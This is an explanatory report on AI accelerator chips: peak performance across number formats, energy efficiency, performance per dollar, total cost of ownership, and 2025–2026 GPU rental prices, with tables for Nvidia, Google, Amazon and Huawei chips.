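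For each chip, Epoch AI records the peak rate in each number format and the highest rate in any format with at least 8 bits. It also calculates TPP, the measure used in the US export rules. The A100's TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800.

To find a doubling time, researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of performance:

log₂(performance) = *a* + *b* × release date (in years).

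The doubling time is 1/*b* years, and performance grows by a factor of 2ᵇ per year. Both depend heavily on which chips are included. For the A100, H100, B200 and Rubin alone, which Nvidia released about two years apart, the 16-bit rate doubles every 1.6 years. Adding the much slower H20, released in 2024, lengthens the doubling time to 2.1 years, although the best available chips are the same.

Epoch AI has used both approaches. In its 2023 study, it fitted the line to all the chips in its sample that had a 32-bit figure, but the sample consisted of chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and these were mostly among the best of their time. Its current trend for energy efficiency covers only leading chips.

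### Peak performance by number format

The rates below are dense, in trillions of operations per second. The 32-bit column shows ordinary arithmetic. From the V100 on, the other rates depend on matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A dash marks a format that brings no extra speed or has no published rate.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit floating point | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
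|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21 | – | – | 16 GB | 0.7 TB/s |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | – | – | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | – | 40 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
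| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Google TPU v5e | 2023 | – | 197 | 394 | – | 16 GB | 0.8 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | – | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | – | 667 | 1,300 | – | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | – | 780–800 | 1,500–1,600 | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |

A single chip name can cover several products. The B200 row describes the 1,200-watt version in Nvidia's GB200 systems. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists a 1,000-watt version that is 10% slower in all three short formats. The B300's power rating also varies by version, and the cloud company Verda gives 1,400 watts for the one in the table.

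Even the basic specifications of Huawei's chips are disputed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists the 16-bit rate of the older Ascend 910B as 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. Huawei has published no 8-bit rate for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about twice the chip's 16-bit rate.

Specifications can also change before a chip ships. Nvidia first advertised a memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second for Rubin, then raised it to 22. In *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) expected the first chips to reach only about 20, because memory makers were struggling to meet the higher target. Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet still listed 22, with its figures marked as preliminary. The current specifications list 19.2. Memory bandwidth matters because a chip can't reach its peak rate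 if data arrives too slowly.

### How the same chip can appear twice as fast

Many headline performance figures assume sparsity. The older form of sparsity required software to first set half the values in a calculation to zero. Chu and colleagues report that programmers mostly ignored it because it made models less accurate.

Halving a chip's sparse rate used to give its dense rate, but this no longer works for Nvidia's newest chips. The B300 has a sparse 4-bit rate of 20,000 trillion operations per second and a dense rate of 15,000 trillion. Rubin has a sparse rate of 50,000 trillion and a dense rate of 35,000 trillion, so halving the sparse rate would underestimate its dense performance by 29%.

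Nvidia's comparisons sometimes mix dense and sparse figures. In its description of the Rubin platform, 4-bit inference performance rises fivefold, from 10,000 to 50,000, but the first number is dense and the second is sparse. Dense performance, which Nvidia lists as training performance, rises 3.5-fold.

Rubin's new form of sparsity may be more useful than the old one. Chu and colleagues describe it as skipping zeros already in the data, which would leave the results unchanged. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia described a somewhat different method in August 2026, in which the chip also skips values close to zero and users have to switch the feature on. Nvidia presented tests in which accuracy stayed close to that of dense operation. Chu and colleagues write that many engineers remain sceptical, and the actual speed depends on how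 many values a model allows the chip to skip.

Mistaking a superchip or a die for a single GPU can also cause an error of a factor of two. Nvidia lists the 8-bit rate of a GB200 "superchip" as 20,000 trillion operations per second. That is a sparse rate for two B200s, so the dense rate of one B200 is 5,000 trillion, a quarter of the published figure. Nvidia for a time called its Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 compute dies, then returned to NVL72, after its 72 complete GPUs. Dividing the rack's performance by 144 therefore gives half the performance of a Rubin GPU.

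A less obvious problem is that 8-bit rates can be for either integers or floating-point numbers. Rubin does 17,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 250 trillion with 8-bit integers, which Nvidia has largely stopped supporting. The A100's 8-bit rate is for integers. A database that compared only integer rates would make Rubin look slower than the A100.

### Where the gains came from

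The A100's data sheet lists rates with and without matrix units, so readers can tell roughly how much speed comes from those units and how much from shorter number formats. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip reaches 78 trillion operations per second without matrix units and 312 trillion with them, a fourfold gain. Moving from 16 to 8 bits further doubles the rate.

A single instruction to a matrix unit starts a large block of multiplications, so the chip spends less effort fetching instructions and moving intermediate results. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit in the same area.

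A comparison of the P100 with the H100 adds the effect of better manufacturing and general design. The H100's 8-bit rate is 187 times the P100's 32-bit rate. This increase is the product of three factors:

- 6.3 from faster ordinary 32-bit arithmetic
- 14.8 from matrix units and the move to 16 bits
- 2 from the move to 8 bits

The first factor comes largely from more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, somewhat more slowly than 32-bit performance. Clock speeds did not change significantly, and dies grew only slightly. Manufacturing equipment limits a single die to 858 square millimetres, and the A100 already measured 826.

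Nvidia got around this limit by joining two dies in one package. The B200 does 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100, but each of its dies does only 1.26 times as many. Most of the increase per chip therefore came from using twice as much silicon.

Rubin also has two dies. Chu and colleagues attribute its 3.5-fold gain over the B200 in the 8- and 4-bit formats to having 1.4 times as many processing blocks (224 instead of 160), matrix units twice as wide, and a 25% faster clock (1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5). Nvidia widened the matrix units only for the 8- and 4-bit formats. The 16-bit rate rose just 1.6-fold, the same as the number of transistors. Moving from 16 to 8 bits therefore raises Rubin's peak rate 4.4-fold instead of doubling it.

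Number formats can't keep getting shorter for long. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, and sees little or no room to go below the 4 bits that some already use. Designers can still devote more of a chip to short formats, as Nvidia did with Rubin, but this helps only developers whose models work well in those formats.

### Trends in peak performance

Epoch AI's 2023 study examined 47 machine learning chips from 2010 to 2023. Their peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the trend line to 1,000 random samples from its list of chips, allowing repeats. The interval accounts for the chance that a few unusual chips shaped the result, but not for errors in data sheets. A comparison group of 1,948 mostly general-purpose GPUs improved at nearly the same rate.

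Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units gave a further one-time gain. Epoch AI estimated this gain at roughly tenfold in its summary and eightfold in its detailed results, which it called very speculative. Only eight chips had the necessary figures, which was too few to estimate a separate trend.

Later estimates of performance growth in a fixed number format differ. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. But when Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it reported that the raw number of operations grew about 20% a year, excluding gains from matrix units and shorter formats. At that rate, performance doubles every 3.8 years.

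The current overall figure, from November 2026, is growth of about 1.6-fold a year per chip since 2015, or a doubling every 18 months. This is much faster than the trend at a fixed format. Nvidia's first and latest chips in the table show how strongly the choice of format affects the rate:

| Basis of comparison | Increase from P100 to Rubin | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 12-fold | 1.28-fold | 2.8 years |
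| 16-bit, with matrix units where available | 190-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3 years |
| Fastest format with at least 8 bits | 830-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.0 year |
| Fastest format of any length | 1,650-fold | 2.1-fold | 0.9 years |

These rates can't replace a fitted trend because they depend only on the first and last chips, both of which were leaders. The introduction of matrix units also inflates the 16-bit rate. Starting from the V100, the first Nvidia chip with these units, 16-bit performance rose 32-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.8 years.

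Estimates of the world's computing power now depend heavily on the choice of number format. For chips up to the B300, converting to H100-equivalents (H100e) gives almost the same result at 8 and 16 bits, but one Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s at 8 bits and only 4.0 at 16 bits. If Nvidia sold 150,000–200,000 Rubin GPUs in its October 2026 quarter, as its revenue suggests, their computing power was 1.3–1.8 million H100e by the usual 8-bit measure, but only 0.6–0.8 million for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers.

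### Performance per watt

Performance per watt is peak performance divided by rated power. It determines how much computing power a given electricity supply can support. The values below are in trillions of operations per second per watt.

| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 300 W | 0.07 | – | – |
| Nvidia V100 | 300 W | 0.42 | – | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.78 | 1.6 | – |
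| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Google TPU v5e | 225 W | 0.88 | 1.8 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 1.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 W | 1.1 | 2.2 | – |

Rated power is an imperfect measure of power consumption. It describes the heat that a cooling system must be able to remove, and designers include different safety margins. A chip can briefly draw more than its rated power, but its average draw is lower. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI considered the rating a reasonable approximation for chips that run continuously, but advised against using it for exact comparisons.

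Users can also change the power limit. Rubin has two standard settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes the extra 500 watts as a way to get more performance from each rack. Chu and colleagues report that the higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less. Some large cloud companies and AI laboratories therefore run their GPUs below the maximum power.

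The H100 and Rubin, released four years apart, illustrate how much the format matters for efficiency. At 16 bits, the calculation is

- H100: 990 ÷ 700 = 1.41
- Rubin: 4,000 ÷ 1,800 = 2.22

Efficiency rose 1.57-fold, or 12% a year, and would take about six years to double. In each chip's fastest format, which is 8 bits for the H100 and 4 bits for Rubin, the result is very different:

- H100: 1,979 ÷ 700 = 2.83
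- Rubin: 35,000 ÷ 1,800 = 19.4

This is a 6.9-fold increase, or 62% a year, with a doubling time of 1.4 years. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, efficiency grew 3.4-fold, or 36% a year. If Rubin needs 2,300 watts to reach its peak rates, the three growth rates fall to 5%, 52% and 28%.

Much of the growth in performance per chip came from higher power consumption. Rubin does 32 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the V100 but has six times the rated power, so its energy efficiency is only 5.3 times as high.

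### The current efficiency trend

The 2023 study found that 32-bit efficiency doubled every 3.0 years. The most efficient chip at 32 bits was Nvidia's L40, with about 0.30 trillion operations per second per watt. The more expensive H100 reaches only 0.10 at 32 bits, although it was designed for large-scale AI training and reaches 1.4 at 16 bits. A 32-bit ranking is therefore a poor guide for AI developers choosing a chip.

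A year later, Epoch AI switched to measuring leading chips in 16-bit matrix arithmetic and found that their energy efficiency doubled every two years (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). The most efficient chip at the time was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* and its November 2026 overview of AI chips both still give efficiency growth of roughly 40% a year. That rate would double efficiency every 2.1 years, but the overview also gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which implies growth of 29% a year. Over ten years, the first rate leads to a 29-fold improvement and the second to a 13-fold one. The 2.7-year figure may be left over from the 2023 study, which found that doubling time for general-purpose GPUs at 32 bits.

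The 16-bit energy efficiency of Nvidia's latest chips has fallen below a trend of 40% growth a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen 3.8-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, but it rose only 1.57-fold. It rose just 7% between the B200 and Rubin, and the 1,000-watt version of the B200 is as efficient as Rubin. Efficiency at 8 bits has risen 3.4-fold since the H100, which is much closer to the trend. A forecaster who uses 40% a year for future chips is therefore assuming, in effect, that developers will train with 8-bit or shorter numbers.

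Chip designers increasingly quote efficiency for whole racks or sites rather than single chips. AMD compares racks with a 2024 baseline, and DataCenterNews reports that AMD's 2026 result combines measurements with modelled estimates. Nvidia now gives figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. The site's 8-bit rate is 7 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9.7 trillion for the GPU alone, because the site's power must also supply everything around the chips.

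### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for computing, but current chips are very far from it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Rubin uses 1,800 ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁶), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, for each 4-bit operation at its peak rate. Even if every operation had to erase 100 bits, Rubin would still use almost 200,000 times the minimum. At 40% a year, efficiency would need about 36 years to improve that much.

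The practical limit for silicon chips is much closer than this calculation suggests, though exactly where it lies is uncertain. Transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch quickly and reliably, and chips also use energy to move data through wires and lose some to current that leaks through transistors when they are off. Shrinking transistors has long reduced the energy per operation, but manufacturers already work close to the scale of individual atoms. Adding more dies to a package doesn't improve efficiency, because power consumption rises along with performance.

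## Price records: how much performance a dollar buys

Performance per dollar is a chip's peak performance divided by its purchase price. Researchers measure its growth either by plotting each chip's performance per dollar against its release date, which counts every chip equally, or by averaging over all chips sold in a quarter, weighting each chip by what buyers spent on it. Epoch AI found a doubling time of about 2.5 years using the first method in 2022, and 1.7 years using the second in 2026. The two studies cover different years, chips and number formats, so the difference doesn't show that progress has sped up.

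### Chips by release date

For the 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each GPU's 32-bit peak rate by its price and fitted a trend line, for the whole list and for several parts of it:

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.5 years | 2.2–2.7 |
| Common in machine learning research | 26 | 2.1 years | 1.5–3.1 |
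| Best value in each month | 57 | 3.0 years | 2.5–3.5 |
| With a known 16-bit rate, measured at 16 bits | 91 | 2.3 years | 1.7–3.6 |

Performance per dollar appears to have improved faster for the GPUs common in machine learning than for other GPUs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that researchers had simply begun to buy better GPUs, so it considered a doubling time of 2.5 years, or growth of about 32% a year, the most reliable figure. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, partly because they used fewer chips. One followed only the best chips over time, which left nine data points.

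Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a newer series of the same kind. It uses peak 32-bit rates and launch prices in 2024 dollars. It covers only GPUs used for major AI models or designed for machine learning, and leaves out TPUs.

Measuring performance at 32 bits can change which of two chips is the better value. At 32 bits, a B200 is 1.2 times as fast as an H100 but costs about 1.4 times as much ($37,300 compared with $26,000), so a dollar spent on a B200 buys 17% less performance than a dollar spent on an H100. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak rate by the bit length, a dollar spent on a B200 buys 76% more.

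Inflation is a smaller problem. Our World in Data adjusts prices with the US consumer price index because no price index for AI hardware exists. The adjusted price measures what else a buyer could have bought with the money.

### Chips weighted by spending

Epoch AI combined sales, prices and TPP for 24 chips in its 2026 study. For each quarter, it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

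where *i* stands for each chip model. The top of the fraction is all the computing power sold in the quarter, and the bottom is all the money spent on it. An excellent chip that few people buy hardly affects the result.

Epoch AI expresses each chip's value relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. That chip offers 15,832 ÷ 26,000, or about 0.61 units of TPP per dollar, and counts as 1. Multiplying each chip's relative value by the spending on it gives the computing power sold, in the same relative units. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the figures are:

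| Chip | Relative performance per dollar | Spending (billions) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.61 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.51 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.03 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.34 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | $9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | – | $60.12 | 139.8 |

GB200 and GB300 here mean single B200 and B300 GPUs in Nvidia's combined systems. The average performance per dollar is 139.8 ÷ 60.12, or 2.32. The TPU v6e offered two and a half times that average but accounted for less than 3% of the spending.

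The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92. The increase over those 11 quarters is 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. Epoch AI reports 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%) because it fits a line to all 12 quarters, and the first quarter lies 29% above that line. Starting one quarter later, at 0.87, gives 48% a year. In the first quarter of 2023, Google's TPUs and other smaller product lines, which offered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's chips, still made up almost a third of spending. By the end of 2023, the H100 had reduced their share to 13%.

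### A flat period and a jump

Performance per dollar didn't grow steadily over these three years. Nearly all the growth came after the middle of 2024, when Nvidia's customers switched from Hopper to Blackwell chips:

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 0.87 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
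| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. A chip's specifications don't improve after its release, so the average can rise only if prices fall or buyers move to chips that offer more performance per dollar. The H100 and H200 accounted for 70–86% of spending from the end of 2023 to mid-2024, and Epoch AI assumes that the H100's price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Sales of the H20 also held the average down, because a dollar spent on it bought less than a third as much TPP as a dollar spent on an H100 in 2025. Without the H20, the average for the last quarter of 2024 would have been 9% higher.

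The average then more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Once most buyers had switched, growth slowed again, to about 2% in the last quarter. The trend therefore depends heavily on one change of chip generation, and projecting it forward at 49% a year assumes that later generations will bring similar gains at a similar pace.

The size of the jump also depends on the number format. The B300's value of 2.33 is consistent only with its 4-bit rate, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. Its 8-bit rate gives 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, the same as the B200's. At 8 bits, the B300's value would be 1.55, lower than that of the cheaper B200. That would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.32 to 1.91 and the growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to 31% a year. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers gains little from the B300's extra 4-bit speed, although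 the chip's larger memory may still justify its price.

Peak rates can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure also reflects memory and communication between chips.

### The price problem

Most AI chips have no official list price. Prices depend on the size of the order, the date and the buyer's relationship with the seller, and the contracts are secret. Epoch AI uses one representative price per chip and, except for the H100 and H200, keeps it the same in every quarter, so its figures don't reflect discounts on ageing chips. Trainium2's performance per dollar rises from 4.19 to 4.38 over two years only because inflation lowers the real value of its fixed price.

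The interval of 36% to 66% does not account for errors in the prices, which can be substantial. Jensen Huang's count of Blackwell chips implied an average price of about $33,400, compared with $39,400 in Epoch AI's sales model. If Blackwell prices were lower by that proportion and Nvidia's revenue were the same, buyers would have received more chips for their money. Average performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 would then be 13% higher, and its growth between the first and last quarters would be 47% a year instead of 40%.

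Prices are even harder to compare between companies. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's high profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those chips Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This is a reasonable measure of what computing power costs Google or Amazon, but it understates the price of TPUs and Trainium chips for an outside customer, who would also pay Google's or Amazon's margin.

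Most of the apparent price advantage of Google's TPU v7 over Nvidia's chips comes from comparing Google's costs with Nvidia's selling prices. At the modelled procurement price of $12,000, the v7 offers 36,912 ÷ 12,000, or about 3.1 units of TPP per dollar, which is 5.0 times the H100's value and more than twice the B300's. At the roughly $25,000 per chip of Anthropic's order, it offers only 2.4 times the H100's value, almost the same as the B300's 2.3. Since that sum probably covers more than the chip, the TPU may still be somewhat better value for an outside buyer.

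The overall trend is less sensitive to this problem because Nvidia received most of the spending. Doubling the prices of the TPU v6e and Trainium2 in the last quarter of 2025 would lower the average by only 5%.

Prices also differ between countries. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a Chinese resale price of about 22 million yuan ($3 million) for a server with eight B300s, up from about 4 million yuan in late 2025. Similar servers cost $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, so a dollar bought 2.5 to 4 times as much computing power there as in China's grey market. The Chinese prices are resellers' quotes in an illegal market, and two of the three resellers said supply was severely limited, so they are weak evidence of what most Chinese developers pay.

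### From the chip to the full cost

The total cost of ownership includes the server, network, building and electricity as well as the chip, over the chip's whole life. For one B300, a rough calculation could look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $43,000, used for 5 years | $8,600 |
| Rest of the server and network | $27,000, used for 5 years | $5,400 |
| Building and power supply | $12 million per megawatt, used for 15 years | $2,200 |
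| Electricity | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 70% of peak power | $1,400 |
| Total | – | $17,600 |

The equipment costs are based on Nvidia's figure of $25 billion in revenue per gigawatt for Blackwell. If a site needs 2.8 kilowatts per B300, the equipment costs $70,000 per GPU, including the chip. The building and electricity costs are round numbers chosen for illustration. The 2.8-kilowatt figure is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 GPUs of this type, or 2.1 kilowatts each, which may leave out cooling.

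The total comes to about $2.00 per hour if the chip is always in use. If it sits idle a fifth of the time, each useful hour costs $2.50. The owner also pays for the equipment and the building in advance, so interest at 10% a year on half the initial investment would add about $0.60 per hour. Staff and repairs would be extra.

In this example, the chip makes up about half of the total cost and electricity only 8%. If Nvidia sold the same chip at half the price, the cost of each operation would fall by 24%. A chip with twice the performance at the same price and power would halve the cost of each operation, because every cost would be spread over twice as many operations.

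How long the equipment lasts affects the hourly cost more than the electricity price does. That cost is $3.10 over three years and $1.70 over six. Many cloud companies assume six years in their accounts, which financial analysts had criticised as too optimistic, according to SemiAnalysis. In practice, an old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and space cost, and more than a new chip could earn with the same power.

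Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt also allows a rough comparison of Blackwell and Rubin that covers all the equipment Nvidia sells. It rises from $25 billion for Blackwell to $40 billion for Rubin, so customers pay 1.6 times as much for each watt of capacity. From the B300 to Rubin, 8-bit performance per watt rises 2.7-fold, so performance per dollar improves by 70%. At 4 bits it improves by only 13%, and at 16 bits it falls by about 22%. These results assume that Nvidia's revenue figures are realistic and that its Blackwell figure applies to the B300.

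### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

The hourly rent for a chip covers everything in the cost table plus the owner's profit. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a price history for the H100. Its composite index combines posted prices with a survey of contracts, while the one-year figures are the middle half of contract prices, all per GPU and hour:

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
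|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Q4 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

H100 rents fell through most of 2025, as expected for an ageing chip. Then the price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40% in five months, from a midpoint of $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite index hardly moved. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to providers changing their posted prices only occasionally, often after contract prices have shifted. By February 2026 the on-demand H100s in its survey had sold out, so often nobody could rent at the posted price. SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 market participants, but it has a financial interest in the market because it sells its price data and helps arrange rentals.

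The increases continued in spring. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the rent for a Blackwell chip had doubled since February and that the H100's had risen 63% in a month. The H100 figure came from the data company Ornn. In October, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to compare rents with January's, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* summarises the results. Rents had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. The H100's rent rose less over the whole period than it had in that single month, so it must have fallen at some other point in the year.

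The level of rents is even harder to establish than their direction. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions at smaller specialised clouds was $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius had just raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks and $6.88 on demand, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026). The highest of these prices is 2.5 times the lowest for the same model of chip, partly because contract length, networking and included services differ.

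Averages over several models can also mislead when the mix of models changes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median posted rent for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But each median covers whatever providers listed that month, and the group includes both a gaming GPU and the far more expensive B300. Some of the increase may have come from providers listing more B300s.

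Companies are trying to create standard prices for GPU rental. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily price assessments for four Nvidia GPUs in December 2026, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible capacity. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, planned to launch futures contracts tied to H100 and B200 rental prices on 5 October. Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that regulatory approval didn't come in time for an early October launch.

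Contract rents for B300s and GB300s began to fall in November, dropping 10% in a month, according to a SemiAnalysis post in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large blocks with fast networks. His company SpaceX has an interest in the price because it rents GPUs to others and wants to rent more for itself. However, its own pricing partly fits his description. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its Blackwell price for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to $10–12.

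Other evidence from the same weeks conflicts. According to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), Ornn's rental price for a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a moderate increase. Brokers told The Information that some AI companies had rented too much capacity and were reselling it, and that multi-year contracts had become much cheaper. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, which summarises those reports, adds that the rental indexes draw mostly on smaller clouds, although the largest cloud companies dominate demand for GPUs.

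### Why rents can rise while new chips improve

The computing power per dollar of rent on one-year H100 contracts fell by 28% between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the preceding year, performance per dollar of purchase price had more than doubled. The two measures can move in opposite directions because purchase prices are for new chips, many of which start running only months later, while rents are for the limited number already running.

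If new chips were plentiful, their lower cost per operation would lower the rent on old ones. At $2.00 an hour, a B300 provides an H100's worth of 8-bit computing power for about $0.80. No developer would then pay $2.74 an hour for an H100, except for work that suits the older chip better. Before late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop sharply as Blackwell arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. Instead, demand grew faster than companies could install chips, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

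When chips are scarce, the rental price of old chips follows that of new ones. Freedom Bunker cites a tracker that put the B300's rent at $7.72 an hour in October 2026. A B300 counts as 2.53 H100s, so this works out to $3.05 an hour for the computing power of one H100, which is between the H100's transaction price and its advertised price that month. Owners of old chips were charging roughly what the same computing power cost on new ones. The difference between this price and the owner's cost of providing the computing power is the owner's profit from scarcity.

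Better software also makes an hour on the same chip worth more, because the chip can do more useful work in that time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with leading models fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Chips improved far more slowly, so most of this decline must have come from other sources, such as more efficient models and competition between developers. Users may be willing to pay more for a more productive chip-hour, but they may also need fewer of them. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI use kept surging in 2026 but spending on it slowed sharply as prices per token fell. Chip rents can't keep rising for long if the companies that pay them earn less for each unit of output.

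Higher equipment prices pushed rents up as well. Memory became much more expensive in early 2026, and SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made existing chips scarcer. In late 2026, a B300 server in the US costs $96,000–150,000 per GPU, well above the $70,000 assumed in the cost table for all of Nvidia's equipment. The B300's performance per dollar at purchase may therefore have fallen in 2026, after the end of Epoch AI's series.

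These prices also change how quickly a chip pays for itself. CFi.CN reports that a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months. A B200 rented out at $8.92 an hour without idle time earns about $59,000 in that period, which may cover a chip and its server at 2025 prices. A company that bought a B300 server in late November 2026 and rented it out at that month's rate of $7.19 per GPU-hour would need 1.5 to 2.4 years to recover the price of the server alone.

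## Tests on running machines: how far real work departs from data-sheet figures

Utilisation, the share of peak performance that chips achieve on real work, is typically 35–50% in large, well-tuned training runs and can drop to 10–20% in poorly tuned work. Peak performance is an even weaker guide to actual speed when chips run finished models for users, because memory and the links between chips are often the limit.

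### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip runs below its peak speed when it has to wait for data from memory. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second but reads only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it must use each byte for about 600 operations to reach its peak. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which reuses each number many times. Other steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, do very few operations per byte and leave most of the chip idle.

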